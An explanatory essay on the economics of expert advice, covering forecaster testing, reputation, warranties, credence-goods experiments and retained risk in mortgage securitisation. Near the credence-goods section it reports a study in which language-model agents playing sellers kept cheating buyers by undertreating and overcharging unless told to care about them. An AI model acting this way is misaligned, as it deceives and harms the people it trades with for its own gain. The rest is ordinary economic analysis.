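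Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) had already found a more general version of the problem. *Contracts and uncertainty* proves that if an informed expert would gain from a contract whatever the true probability is, an ignorant one can gain from it too. Under one of the paper's contracts, an expert who announces a probability of 0.5 receives 1.35 if the event happens and pays 1.15 if it does not. The payments are reversed for an announcement just below 0.5. An ignorant expert could lose money with either announcement, but one who tosses a coin to choose between them gains 0.1 on average whether or not the event happens.

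The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the client wants to attract an expert whatever the true probability is. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) argues that a client should not try to hire experts whose knowledge would not help with the decision. It shows that screening becomes possible if the client can rule out enough probabilities. Roughly, the remaining set must have gaps, so that a mixture of probabilities in the set may fall outside it.

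Suppose the company knows that a proper market study will always put the chance of high demand at either 0.8 or 0.3. The company offers a fee of 22, leaving aside the consultant's commission, and charges the quadratic fine described above.

| What the consultant knows | Average fine | Average gain from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Strong case (0.8) | 16 | 6 |
| Weak case (0.3) | 21 | 1 |
| Nothing beyond the overall average (0.47) | 24.9 | −2.9 |

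A consultant who has skipped the study turns the contract down. Randomising the forecast would not help them, because the average fine for any random mixture of forecasts is at least 25 in one of the two outcomes. A consultant who knew the chance was exactly 0.5 would also refuse, but the plant would then only break even, so the company loses nothing without that advice. The contract would be a mistake if a study might put the chance at 0.6. The plant would then be worth 20 on average, but the average fine would be 24, so the consultant would refuse to report the finding.

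Competition can also screen out uninformed experts. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) presents a contract for two competing experts, based on the quadratic score. Only informed experts accept it, even if the client observes just one event.

In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski aim only to limit the harm that ignorant experts can do, rather than to find out who is informed. The expert chooses a grace period, during which the client cannot end the contract. After that, the client permanently dismisses the expert if following the advice has earned less on average, after paying for the expert's time, than the client would have earned without it. Until any dismissal, the client pays the expert enough to cover that time, plus a small share of the extra earnings. An informed expert chooses a grace period long enough to survive early bad luck,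 and the share gives the expert a reason to be honest.

The client needs to be patient. Suppose a useless expert talks the company into 20 plants that each lose 100 before the grace period ends. The total loss of 2,000 averages 2 per decision over 1,000 decisions, but 50 per decision over 40. Olszewski and Peski prove that a client who cares only about the long-run average gets almost everything that an honest expert could provide and loses almost nothing to an ignorant one. If the client values early earnings even slightly more than late ones, this is no longer exactly possible. A very patient client can still come close if they can rehire experts after dismissing them, but generally not if every dismissal is final. In that case, the client may have to employ an expert through a useless period to have them available later, and can safely pay for the wait only if things go well. An expert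 who already knows that things will go well is then certain to collect the extra pay.

The client must also know what it would have earned without the advice, and must commit to following the expert's forecasts.

### Reputation as a penalty

Most experts face no formal fine for a failed forecast, but they may lose future work, which can keep them honest. *Experts and Their Records* studies a market in which customers see only which treatments an expert has provided in the past, as a patient might see how often a surgeon operates. If all experts have the same costs and profits, and new customers favour those who have provided fewer of the profitable treatments, experts can find it worthwhile to always recommend what the customer needs. If customers don't know how much a particular expert earns from each treatment, complete honesty is impossible, but experts who care enough about future profits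 may still be honest almost all the time.

Joel Sobel's 1985 model of credibility shows the limits of a good record. A decision-maker repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and learns after each decision whether the advice was true. An enemy has reason to be truthful at first, because trust makes a later lie more effective. Suppose an adviser expects to earn 5 a year from trusting clients for another ten years. A lie that gains 20 isn't worth the loss of 50 in future income, but one that gains 200 is. Years of honest advice on small matters give little protection when a much larger decision comes up. If honest forecasts can also fail, which they can't in this model, clients have to allow for bad luck, and an adviser who lies loses less future income.

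Concern for reputation can even make an honest adviser lie. In a 2001 paper, Stephen Morris considered an adviser who wants what the client wants but is afraid of looking biased. Suppose half of all consultants take commissions and always say "build", while the honest half say it only in the strong case, which occurs a third of the time. A client who hears "build" lowers their estimate of the chance that the consultant is honest from 50% to 25%. Even if the plant is built and demand turns out high, the estimate rises only to 36%. If the consultant says "don't build", the client is certain the consultant is honest. An honest consultant with a strong case may therefore advise against a good plant to protect future business. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information.

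Pavesi and Scotti (2019) argue in *Good Lies* that honesty for the sake of reputation has another drawback. If biased experts tell the truth to protect their reputation, the client makes better decisions today but learns only how able the experts are, not which of them are biased. Some lying now can help the client choose better experts later, as long as the lies come mainly from the biased ones.

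Forecasters may also want to appear skilled. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that this makes honest forecasting hard to sustain. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a recession at 10%. Half of all economists have research methods that are always right, the other half have methods no better than a coin toss, and none of them knows which group they are in. An economist whose research points to a recession should now put the chance at 25%. Clients who take forecasts at face value start with a 50% belief that the economist is skilled, which rises to 67% after a correct forecast and falls to zero after a wrong one. This economist can therefore expect that belief to average 17% after predicting a recession and 50% after predicting none. Every economist predicts no recession, and clients never learn that some had reason to put the chance at 25%.

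These clients in effect impose a flat fine, since they punish a wrong answer equally whether the question was easy or hard. They would do better to ask for probabilities and grade them with a proper scoring rule, although a forecaster worried about their career may still care more about what clients infer about them than about the score.

Careers in finance fit some of this theory. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers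 valued, so the study doesn't prove that optimism itself brought the promotions. An earlier paper by Hong, Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts.

### Experts with little left to lose

Forecasters with a good position to protect have reason to be cautious, but those about to lose their position have reason to be bold. Suppose an analyst will be dismissed unless the next forecast beats everyone else's. Agreeing with the consensus guarantees dismissal. A bold forecast with a 10% chance of being right gives the analyst a 10% chance of staying, and being wrong leaves the analyst no worse off than agreeing would. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a similar effect in contests where only the best forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another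 because the prize is worth more if fewer people share the winning forecast.

A limit on what the expert can pay has the same effect on a formal fine. If an expert who gives a prediction a probability of 0.8 has only 5 left, the quadratic fine for an honest forecast that fails falls from 64 to 5. An honest forecast then costs the expert 4.2 on average, while a claim of certainty costs 1. The fine for a failed prediction no longer rises with the expert's stated confidence, so nothing deters overstatement.

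Fund managers can profit from such a limit for years before anyone notices. Suppose a manager with no skill uses a fund of 100 to insure others against an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. At a fair price, the fund gains 11% in a year without the event and loses everything in a year with it, so on average it earns nothing. The manager still has a 59% chance of gaining 11% five years in a row. A manager who takes a fifth of each year's gain keeps those fees when the event happens, and the investors bear the loss. Foster and Vohra note that standard performance measures don't detect this, because they are designed for returns that follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with few extreme losses. Researchers have designed alternatives, similar to proper scoring rules, under which an uninformed manager can't raise their score by departing from a benchmark portfolio.

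## Warranties and liability for outcomes

A warranty is a promise to compensate the other party if a stated outcome does not occur, as when a manufacturer promises to repair a washing machine that breaks within two years. Unlike the fund manager's investors, a buyer with a warranty can pass part of a loss back to the expert.

Under a warranty, the seller pays a buyer who relied on the seller's claim whenever the product fails. Unlike a fine for lying, the payment is due whatever the seller knew, so sellers will offer a warranty only if the sale is worth more to them than the payments they expect to make. A warranty also differs from a bet, which can pay either side and can be made by two people who have no other dealings.

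### A warranty on the plant

Suppose the consultant promises to pay the company W if it builds the plant on the consultant's advice and demand turns out low. The consultant still earns 20 from the construction firm if the company builds, and earns nothing by advising against the plant. In the strong case, demand is low one time in five, so recommending the plant earns the consultant 20 − 0.2W on average. In the weak case, demand is low seven times in ten, so the average is 20 − 0.7W.

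The consultant should recommend the plant in the strong case but not in the weak one. In the strong case, 20 − 0.2W must be at least zero, so W can be at most 100. In the weak case, 20 − 0.7W must be at most zero, so W must be at least 20/0.7, or about 28.6. Any warranty between 28.6 and 100 meets both conditions.

More generally, a consultant who thinks high demand has probability p recommends building if (1 − p)W is at most 20, which means p is at least 1 − 20/W.

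| Warranty W | Lowest probability at which the consultant recommends building | Consultant's average from recommending a strong case | Consultant's average from recommending a weak case | Company's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 12 | −8 | 22.7 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 4 | −36 | 25.3 |
| 150 | 0.87 | −10 | −85 | 0 |

The consultant recommends every plant if the warranty is 20, but won't risk recommending even a strong case if it is 150, so the company loses a good project.

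With a warranty of 40, the consultant ends up with 20 if demand is high and, after paying the warranty, −20 if it is low. Before any warranty payment, the company gains 100 from the plant if demand is high and loses 100 if it is low. The consultant's payoff is therefore always one fifth of the company's gain or loss, so the consultant recommends building exactly when the probability of high demand is at least 0.5, the point at which the company breaks even. If the company would instead gain G or lose L, the matching warranty would be 20(G + L)/G, which is 80 for a plant that could gain 100 or lose 300.

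The company does not have to know the consultant's commission exactly, because a warranty of 40 separates the strong and weak cases for any commission between 8 and 28. The flat payment for a report of "weak" had to match the commission. With a warranty, the company needs to observe demand only if it builds. It also earns more than the 20 that honest advice is worth, because in the strong case the consultant gives up an average of 8 from the commission.

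The warranty should cover only plants that the consultant has recommended. It cuts the company's loss from 100 to 60, so a company with cover for every plant would expect to gain by building at any probability of success above 0.375. The company would then build some plants that the consultant had advised against, and the consultant would have to pay part of any loss.

### Why sellers offer warranties

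Grossman's argument about boxes of apples applies to claims that a buyer can check. He also models sellers who can't prove their product's quality at a reasonable cost, although everyone can see afterwards whether the product broke. He concludes that buyers should then be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty.

Suppose a single seller has a machine that is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. Only the seller knows the chance π that it will work. A full warranty pays the buyer 100 if the machine breaks, so the buyer will pay up to 100 for the machine and warranty together, whatever π is. After warranty payments, the seller keeps 100π on average, which is 90 if π is 0.9 and 50 if π is 0.5.

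Now suppose the seller asks for 70 and offers no warranty. The seller does better this way than with a full warranty only if π is below 0.7. But a machine that works less than 70% of the time isn't worth 70 to the buyer, so the buyer should refuse. The same argument rules out every partial warranty. At a price of 100 with full cover, the buyer is just willing to buy, so any other contract that leaves the seller better off must leave the buyer worse off than not buying. A buyer who dislikes risk has even more reason to refuse, because partial cover leaves the buyer with some of the risk.

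Every seller in this model offers the same full warranty, so the buyer never learns how good the machine is, and doesn't need to. In Michael Spence's 1977 model, by contrast, as Grossman describes it, many sellers compete, production costs vary with quality, and buyers differ in how much they dislike risk. Firms with better products offer more cover, so buyers can judge quality from the warranty.

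A warranty can distinguish a reliable firm from an unreliable one because it costs the reliable firm less. Suppose one firm's machines fail 10% of the time and another's fail 40% of the time. A warranty that pays the buyer 100 if the machine fails costs the first firm an average of 10 per machine and the second firm 40. If buyers will pay 25 more for a machine with a warranty, the reliable firm gains 15 per machine by offering one, while the unreliable firm would lose 15. If buyers would pay 50 more, both firms would offer warranties, and a warranty would no longer distinguish them.

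In Spence's model, buyers have to know how warranties relate to quality in the market, which they might learn from experience or published tests, so his argument is better suited to an established market. Grossman's is better suited to a new product with one seller, because buyers need only work out who would gain from offering less than full cover.

Warranties also have an advantage over some other signals of quality. Kirmani and Rao (2000), in *No Pain, No Gain*, contrast them with heavy advertising, which a firm must pay for in advance and which makes sense only if satisfied customers come back. A warranty requires no upfront spending or repeat customers, so it suits products that people rarely replace.

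If warranties work this well, they should be more common, and Grossman himself was surprised that they aren't. People buy health insurance, but usually not from their doctor, and theft insurance, but not from whoever sold them a burglar alarm. An ordinary insurer who doesn't know how good each doctor or alarm is will charge everyone the same, so buyers learn nothing about the seller from the insurance.

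### Careless buyers, silent buyers and empty promises

Moral hazard is part of the explanation. Grossman's main argument assumes that the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails. Kirmani and Rao cite Cooper and Ross (1985) and Lutz (1989) for the objection that a warranty may attract careless buyers or encourage buyers to abuse its terms. For instance, a buyer can order software, copy it and return it as faulty.

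Suppose the machine fails 10% of the time if the buyer spends 5 on maintenance and 30% of the time otherwise. Maintenance is worth paying for because it prevents an average loss of 20, but a buyer with full cover has no reason to pay for it. The buyer will maintain the machine only if a failure costs them at least 25 after the warranty payment, so the warranty can pay at most 75. A reliable seller therefore has a good reason to offer less than full cover, and the buyer would be wrong to take partial cover as a sign of poor quality.

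Grossman notes that his result holds under this kind of moral hazard as long as the best level of cover is the same for every quality, but the best level may vary with quality. If a worse machine fails 40% of the time however well the buyer looks after it, full cover does no harm. If everyone knew each machine's quality, the worse machine would carry a warranty of 100 and the better one 75.

A warranty can also make the company with the new plant careless. Suppose a marketing campaign would cost the company 18 and raise the probability of high demand by 0.1. Without a warranty, high demand is worth 200 more to the company than low demand, so the campaign is worth 20 and the company runs it. With a warranty of 40, which the consultant pays if demand is low, the difference shrinks to 160. The campaign is then worth only 16, so the company drops it, and the consultant is more likely to have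 to pay.

Other buyers never claim. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, studies a market in which half the buyers claim on a broken product and half don't. Suppose a firm spends 50q² to make a product that works with probability q, and the warranty pays 80 if it fails. If every buyer claims, the firm's average cost is 50q² + 80(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.8. If only half claim, the firm expects to pay out half as much on each failure and chooses a q of 0.4. If nobody claims, it chooses zero.

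Buyers who never claim on a warranty therefore cannot have a market of their own. They would like a reliable product without a warranty, but a firm that sold only to them would gain by cutting quality to nothing. They are better off buying the same product as everyone else and paying for a warranty they will never use, because other buyers' claims give the firm a reason to make the product well. Golding finds that many combinations of warranty and quality can then persist, some better for buyers who claim and others better for those who don't. In an extension, firms also choose how much trouble it is to claim, and they have no incentive to minimize it.

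Some warranties are almost impossible to use. Kirmani and Rao give the example of a light bulb with a 1,000-hour warranty, which is hard to claim because hardly anyone counts the hours.

Finally, the seller may be unable or unwilling to pay. If the consultant can pay no more than 25, recommending a weak plant earns an average of 20 − 17.5 = 2.5, however large the payment promised in the contract. The consultant will therefore recommend every plant. Similarly, a seller who plans to disappear can offer the most generous warranty. Kirmani and Rao conclude that a warranty works only if the courts will enforce it or the seller has a reputation to lose. They report that in an experiment by Boulding and Kirmani (1993), warranties signalled quality only for reputable firms. This is awkward for the theory, because firms without a reputation most need another signal.

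This problem is easy to see in online marketplaces, where buyers often deal with sellers they have never heard of. On eBay, a buyer can check a seller's record when deciding whether to trust a used car's warranty. A good record makes the warranty more believable, but a new seller doesn't have one. The marketplace can make a new seller's warranty credible by refunding buyers itself and recovering the money from the seller, but it then takes on the risk that the seller won't pay.

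### Do better products carry longer warranties?

If warranties signal quality, as Spence suggested, more reliable products should have better warranties. Wiener tested this on durable goods in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (1985). According to Kirmani and Rao, his results and those of Kelley (1988) suggest that the warranties did signal reliability. Earlier work by Gerner and Bryant and by George Priest had found little support for the idea. Priest argued in 1981 that a warranty mainly divides responsibility for failures between the manufacturer and the buyer, assigning each failure to whichever of them can prevent or insure against it more cheaply.

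A correlation between warranty length and reliability can't show whether firms use warranties as signals. Longer warranties might go with better products because good firms use them to signal quality, or because covering a reliable product is cheap. Nor does a negative correlation show that warranties carry no information. Balachander (2001), in *Warranty Signalling and Reputation*, models a new product that competes with an established one, and finds that the less reliable of the two may carry the longer warranty. This can happen because buyers know less about the new product. Suppose they know that the established product fails 5% of the time, but think the new one might fail either 10% or 30% of the time. The established firm doesn't need a warranty to show that its product is reliable, but a newcomer with a 10% failure rate may need a long one to show that its rate isn't 30%, even though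 its product is still the less reliable of the two.

Among American cars, longer warranties have accompanied both higher and lower reliability. The University of South Carolina gives examples from 2008, when Suzuki covered the engine and transmission for seven years or 100,000 miles, while Nissan, which had higher reliability scores, offered five years or 60,000 miles. But Lexus, which was more reliable than its sister brand Toyota, offered six years or 70,000 miles against Toyota's five years or 60,000. *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* (2022) suggests that the relationship between reliability and warranty length is U-shaped. In its model, a manufacturer can interfere in the second-hand market, for instance by buying back used products, and only manufacturers with very high or very low reliability gain from offering a long warranty.

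If that is right, it helps explain the earlier disagreement. A study that compared mostly good and excellent products would find that the more reliable ones have longer warranties, and one that compared poor products with average ones would find the reverse. A long warranty is then useful as insurance, but it is weak evidence of quality unless the buyer also knows something about the seller.

### Experts who sell the remedy

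A washing machine's owner can see when it stops working, but a garage customer may not know whether the car needed a new cooler or only a new gasket, and may never find out which one the mechanic fitted. Economists call such services credence goods. The mechanic can cheat by doing too little to fix the car (undertreatment), doing more than it needs (overtreatment), or charging for work not done (overcharging).

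*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that tested several remedies with 936 students. The students traded over 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers then decided whether to trade. Anyone who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

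Without rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment solves the problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer. If prices are whole numbers, the buyer will pay no more than 3. At that price the seller earns only 1 and would rather stay out, so in theory there should be no trade.

Either of two rules should fix this:

- Liability requires the seller to solve the problem. The seller can still charge the higher price every time, but buyers will accept a price of 8, because they are certain to get something worth 10. The seller's average cost is 4, so both sides gain.
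- Verifiability requires the seller to charge for the treatment actually given. Sellers can then post prices of 6 and 10, which give them a profit of 4 on either treatment and so no reason to choose the wrong one. Buyers pay 8 on average and again expect to gain 2.

Dulleck and colleagues also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether buyers could choose among the four sellers or were assigned one at random. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

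| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers anonymous and assigned at random | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyers recognise sellers | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Buyers choose among sellers | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Buyers recognise and choose | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability worked almost as well as predicted. With sellers assigned at random, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82%. Verifiability alone had almost no benefit. Sellers undertreated 53% of buyers with major problems under no rule and 60% under verifiability, and buyers in both markets would have earned more by staying out.

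Only the two verifiability results with competition improved on the top row by more than chance could easily explain. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but the undertreatment rate with competition and no rule was 73%. Letting buyers recognise sellers also increased trade in the market without rules, but sellers did not undertreat less often, and the added trust mostly benefited them.

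Liability raised the average price from 7.1 to 7.8 when sellers were assigned to buyers at random. When liable sellers also had to compete, the average price fell to 5.4, and most of the gains went to buyers. Sellers then earned 1.2 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

### Why verifiability failed

Under verifiability, sellers could have removed the temptation to cheat by setting prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments, but they did so only about 4% of the time. The most popular prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, and so gains by undertreating. The prices still look fair, because an honest seller and the buyer would each gain 3 on average.

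Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. When sellers posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave them a profit of 2 on each treatment, they overtreated 38% of the buyers with minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues think a dislike of inequality may explain this. An honest seller would earn 2 while the buyer gained 6. The seller could reduce the buyer's gain to 2, without earning less, by giving the expensive treatment instead.

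*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a follow-up experiment in which fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved in the purely selfish way that the standard theory assumes. This variety in motives also helps explain why the market without rules did better than predicted. Theory expects every seller in that market to cheat, so kind sellers can only improve the result. Sellers who resent the buyer's gains can only worsen the result in markets where theory expects everyone to be honest because cheating brings no profit. Liability leaves both kinds of seller less room to affect the result, because it rules out undertreatment, and a seller who can overcharge only wastes money by overtreating.

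Verifiability can also fail to keep experts honest when buyers don't know the experts' costs. In a model by Hilger (2016), some experts specialise in minor problems and others in major ones, so the same pair of prices may give one expert equal margins and tempt another to cheat. Buyers who can't tell the specialists apart don't know which prices to trust.

### Later experiments and real repair shops

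*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the experiment online with American adults, who chose among four sellers and played each version of the market only once. Liability again made the market more efficient, and verifiability did not. The agreement between the two studies is useful because the original participants were students who had 16 rounds to learn from one another.

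Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the objectives, these sellers drew customers away from selfish ones, and the market became very efficient even without rules. The gain disappeared when the objectives were hidden. The experiment guaranteed that buyers saw the real objective, whereas an ordinary seller could misstate it.

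In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. In single rounds, most markets without liability broke down, but all buyers took part when sellers were liable. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most buyers into the markets without liability too, but the sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about buyers. The buyers focused on low prices and ignored what the margins implied about the sellers' incentives.

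Other studies give mixed results on competition and reputation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which sellers undertreated and overcharged buyers more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Low prices made a good reputation less valuable, and buyers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them. Letting all buyers see each seller's history did not reliably reduce fraud. In Germany, garages with more competitors nearby were less likely to cheat undercover customers. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The number of other dentists nearby made no difference.

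Schneider (2012) took cars to American garages, posing either as a newcomer looking for a regular mechanic or as someone about to leave town. More than half of the repairs the mechanics made were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%, but Schneider found no sign that it made the mechanics more honest about repairs. Online ratings look more promising. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which ratings improved outcomes for customers, but giving customers the chance to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

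Fraud can increase when someone other than the customer pays the bill. Computer repair shops in Austria charged about €70 on average, but over 80% more when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay. Taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, compared with 20% of other passengers. Sellers know that these customers have little reason to check the bill. Outside insurance can therefore make an expert less honest, whereas a warranty makes the expert bear the cost.

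### Liability outside the laboratory

Liability in these experiments was perfect, because the rules did not allow sellers to undertreat. A real seller can undertreat and risk having to pay. In the experimental market, a seller who charges the same price for both treatments saves 4 by giving the cheap one to a buyer with a major problem. A warranty deters this only if the seller expects to pay at least 4 for each failure. If buyers can prove only half of the failures, the warranty must pay at least 8.

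Proof is often the main difficulty. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient may know that a treatment has not relieved the pain but be unable to show this in court. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that many illnesses have no sure cure, so a failed treatment does not show that the doctor did too little. A repaired car may break down a few weeks later because of the repair, the owner's driving or an unrelated fault. A longer liability period covers more bad repairs, but it makes the mechanic pay for more failures the repair did not cause and gives the owner less reason to take care.

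The size of the warranty payment matters when the expert is unsure of the diagnosis. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a car has a major problem. The expensive repair costs 4 more than the cheap one, and a failed repair costs the customer 10. The cheap repair is the better choice because its average loss is 2, less than the 4 it saves. If the law requires the mechanic to solve the problem whatever the cost, the mechanic will always choose the expensive repair. A warranty of 30 has the same effect, because the cheap repair would then cost the mechanic an average of 6 in claims. With a warranty of 10, equal to the customer's loss, the average claim cost falls to 2, so the mechanic chooses the cheap repair.

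## Keeping a share of the risk

A warranty pays out only if the buyer can prove a failure and the seller can still pay. A seller who keeps a share of the asset bears that share of any loss without the buyer having to make a claim. The warranty of 40 in effect gave the consultant a one-fifth share in the plant, and an owner who sells four fifths of a business has the same share from the start.

Leland and Pyle's *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977) shows how a retained share can reveal what the seller knows. In their model, an entrepreneur needs outside money for a project and knows better than investors how much it is likely to earn. Investors can't check the entrepreneur's description, but they can see how much of the project the entrepreneur keeps.

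### Why poor prospects are expensive to hold

Suppose a founder is selling a firm that will be worth 100 on average if its prospects are good and 60 if they are poor. Only the founder knows which. The founder dislikes the risk of having so much wealth in one firm. Keeping the whole firm is as bad as losing 80, and keeping half is as bad as losing 20, because the burden grows with the square of the share. Investors don't mind the risk because they own pieces of many firms.

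The table shows what the founder ends up with, after allowing for risk, if investors believe the prospects are good.

| Share the founder keeps | Prospects really are good | Prospects are poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 95 | 85 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 75% | 55 | 25 |

A founder with poor prospects can admit this and sell the whole firm for 60. Pretending that prospects are good is worthwhile if the founder must keep a quarter of the firm, but not if the stake is more than half. Keeping a given stake imposes the same burden of risk on both founders, but the one with poor prospects also keeps shares worth only 60% of what investors would have paid for them.

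If investors believe only founders who keep half their shares, founders with good prospects keep half and end up with 80, while the others sell everything for 60. In this outcome, called separation, good founders lose 20 because they are less diversified. That loss can be pure waste. If half of all founders had good prospects and investors ignored how many shares they kept, every firm would sell for 80. Good founders would do as well as before, and the others would get 20 more.

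Separation is useful when some projects should not go ahead. If setting up a firm costs 70, a price of 80 attracts founders whose firms will be worth only 60. Leland and Pyle warn that a large supply of such projects can lower the average value below the cost, so that investors refuse to finance even the good ones. If investors instead judge each firm by the share its founder keeps, a founder with poor prospects can't recover the 70 and stays out.

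### A share for every value

In Leland and Pyle's model, prospects can take any value. Let a be the share kept, V(a) the value that investors infer from it, and K the project's cost. The number b measures the founder's dislike of risk, and Z is the part of the project's variance that is unrelated to the wider market. Keeping slightly more raises the price of the part sold, 1 − a, but adds to the founder's risk. If investors infer the true value, the founder's best choice balances the two effects:

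(1 − a)V′(a) = bZa.

The value of a project whose founder keeps nothing must equal its cost. If investors paid more than that, people would set up worthless projects and sell them whole. Leaving aside interest and the market's own risk, the solution is

V(a) = K − bZ[ln(1 − a) + a].

The table uses a K of 100 and a bZ of 100.

| Share kept | Value investors infer | Gain over cost | Burden of risk | Founder's net gain |
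|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 102.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 111.1 | 11.1 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 131.6 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| 80% | 180.9 | 80.9 | 32.0 | 48.9 |

A founder whose project is worth 111.1 does best by keeping 40%. Keeping 60% would suggest a value of 131.6 but reduce the net gain from 3.1 to 1.3, and keeping 20% would reduce it to 2.1. Signaling uses up the largest fraction of the gain when a project is only slightly worthwhile, but every project worth more than its cost still goes ahead. If the project worth 111.1 had twice the variance, keeping about 30% would convey its value, because keeping any given share would be a larger sacrifice.

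Leland and Pyle also apply the idea to people who sell research. If customers can't tell good research from bad, they pay a price that reflects the average, and careful researchers can't cover their costs. A researcher can instead buy assets based on the research and sell claims on the portfolio while keeping a visible stake in it. Leland and Pyle suggest this is one reason banks and similar intermediaries exist.

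### What mortgage sponsors kept

In a mortgage securitisation, a sponsor, usually a bank, assembles thousands of home loans and sells investors claims on the repayments, divided into slices. Losses fall first on the equity slice, then on a middle slice, and last on the senior slice, which has the highest credit rating. Sponsors typically sold the other slices and initially kept the equity slice.

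Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, tested whether the size of the equity slice revealed anything about the loans. They collected 234 American deals from 2001, 2002 and 2005, containing more than 500,000 loans, which they followed until the end of 2011. The slice averaged only 1.25% of a deal, or about $10 million in a typical pool of $775 million.

Sponsors had the largest information advantage over investors on loans for which the lender had verified neither the borrower's income nor their assets. Deals with more of these loans had larger equity slices. Among deals with similar credit scores and other visible features, those with an above-median equity slice had a delinquency rate 1.8 percentage points lower. This relationship was concentrated in deals with many unverified loans, and was stronger if the sponsor had also made the loans. The size of the middle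 slice did not predict delinquency. Investors paid more for securities with the same credit rating if the equity slice beneath them was larger.

This pattern fits Leland and Pyle's theory well, but the effect is small next to an average delinquency rate of 28%. The data show the slice when the deal was made, but not how long the sponsor held it. Begley and Purnanandam argue that even a temporary holding was costly, because it tied up capital and the likely buyers of equity slices were hedge funds that could recognise a bad pool. *Agency Conflicts and Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), a research review, similarly reports that poorly documented loans performed better when the issuer was affiliated with the lender or had a valuable reputation at stake.

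The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires sponsors of many American securitisations to keep at least 5% of the credit risk and not to sell or hedge it for a set period. They can hold 5% of every slice, a first-loss slice worth 5% of the deal, or a mixture. Mortgages that meet certain standards are exempt. European Union law also requires 5%.

The two forms of stake expose the sponsor to different losses. The table shows the sponsor's loss on a pool of 100.

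| What the sponsor keeps | Pool loses 1 | Pool loses 5 | Pool loses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-loss slice of 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First-loss slice of 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% of every slice | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |

A sponsor that holds the first-loss slice has a strong reason to avoid small losses, but no reason to care how much more the pool loses once that slice is wiped out. Holding 5% of every slice gives the sponsor a weak incentive to avoid losses of any size.

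A compulsory minimum also doesn't help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones, since all sellers hold it. In the earlier example, a founder with poor prospects who kept 5% and passed for one with good prospects would end up with 97.8, compared with 60 for admitting the truth. Only a seller who keeps more than the minimum sends a signal. Begley and Purnanandam studied slices that sponsors chose for themselves, so their results are not evidence that a uniform 5% improves lending.

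### Promises about the loans

Sponsors also made contractual promises about individual loans, and generally had to buy back any that broke those promises. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that between 7% and 14% of loans misstated the borrower's housing equity, the part of the home's value not covered by debt. A sponsor could overstate this equity by leaving out a second mortgage on the same house. The misreported loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones, and every reputable intermediary sold some.

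The promise to buy back bad loans was a weak deterrent because investors had to discover and prove each breach. Suppose a false description raises a loan's price by 5, the loan has a 30% chance of defaulting, and buying it back after a default costs the sponsor 50. If investors prove every breach after a default, the lie costs the sponsor 15 on average. If they prove only one in four, it costs 3.75, which is less than the 5 gained, so the sponsor profits from lying. A sponsor that goes bankrupt before buying the loan back pays even less.

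An earlier version of the paper, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin's *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2013), found no evidence that securities containing misdescribed loans sold for less. Investors could see the size of an equity slice and paid for it, but they could not see an unreported second mortgage.

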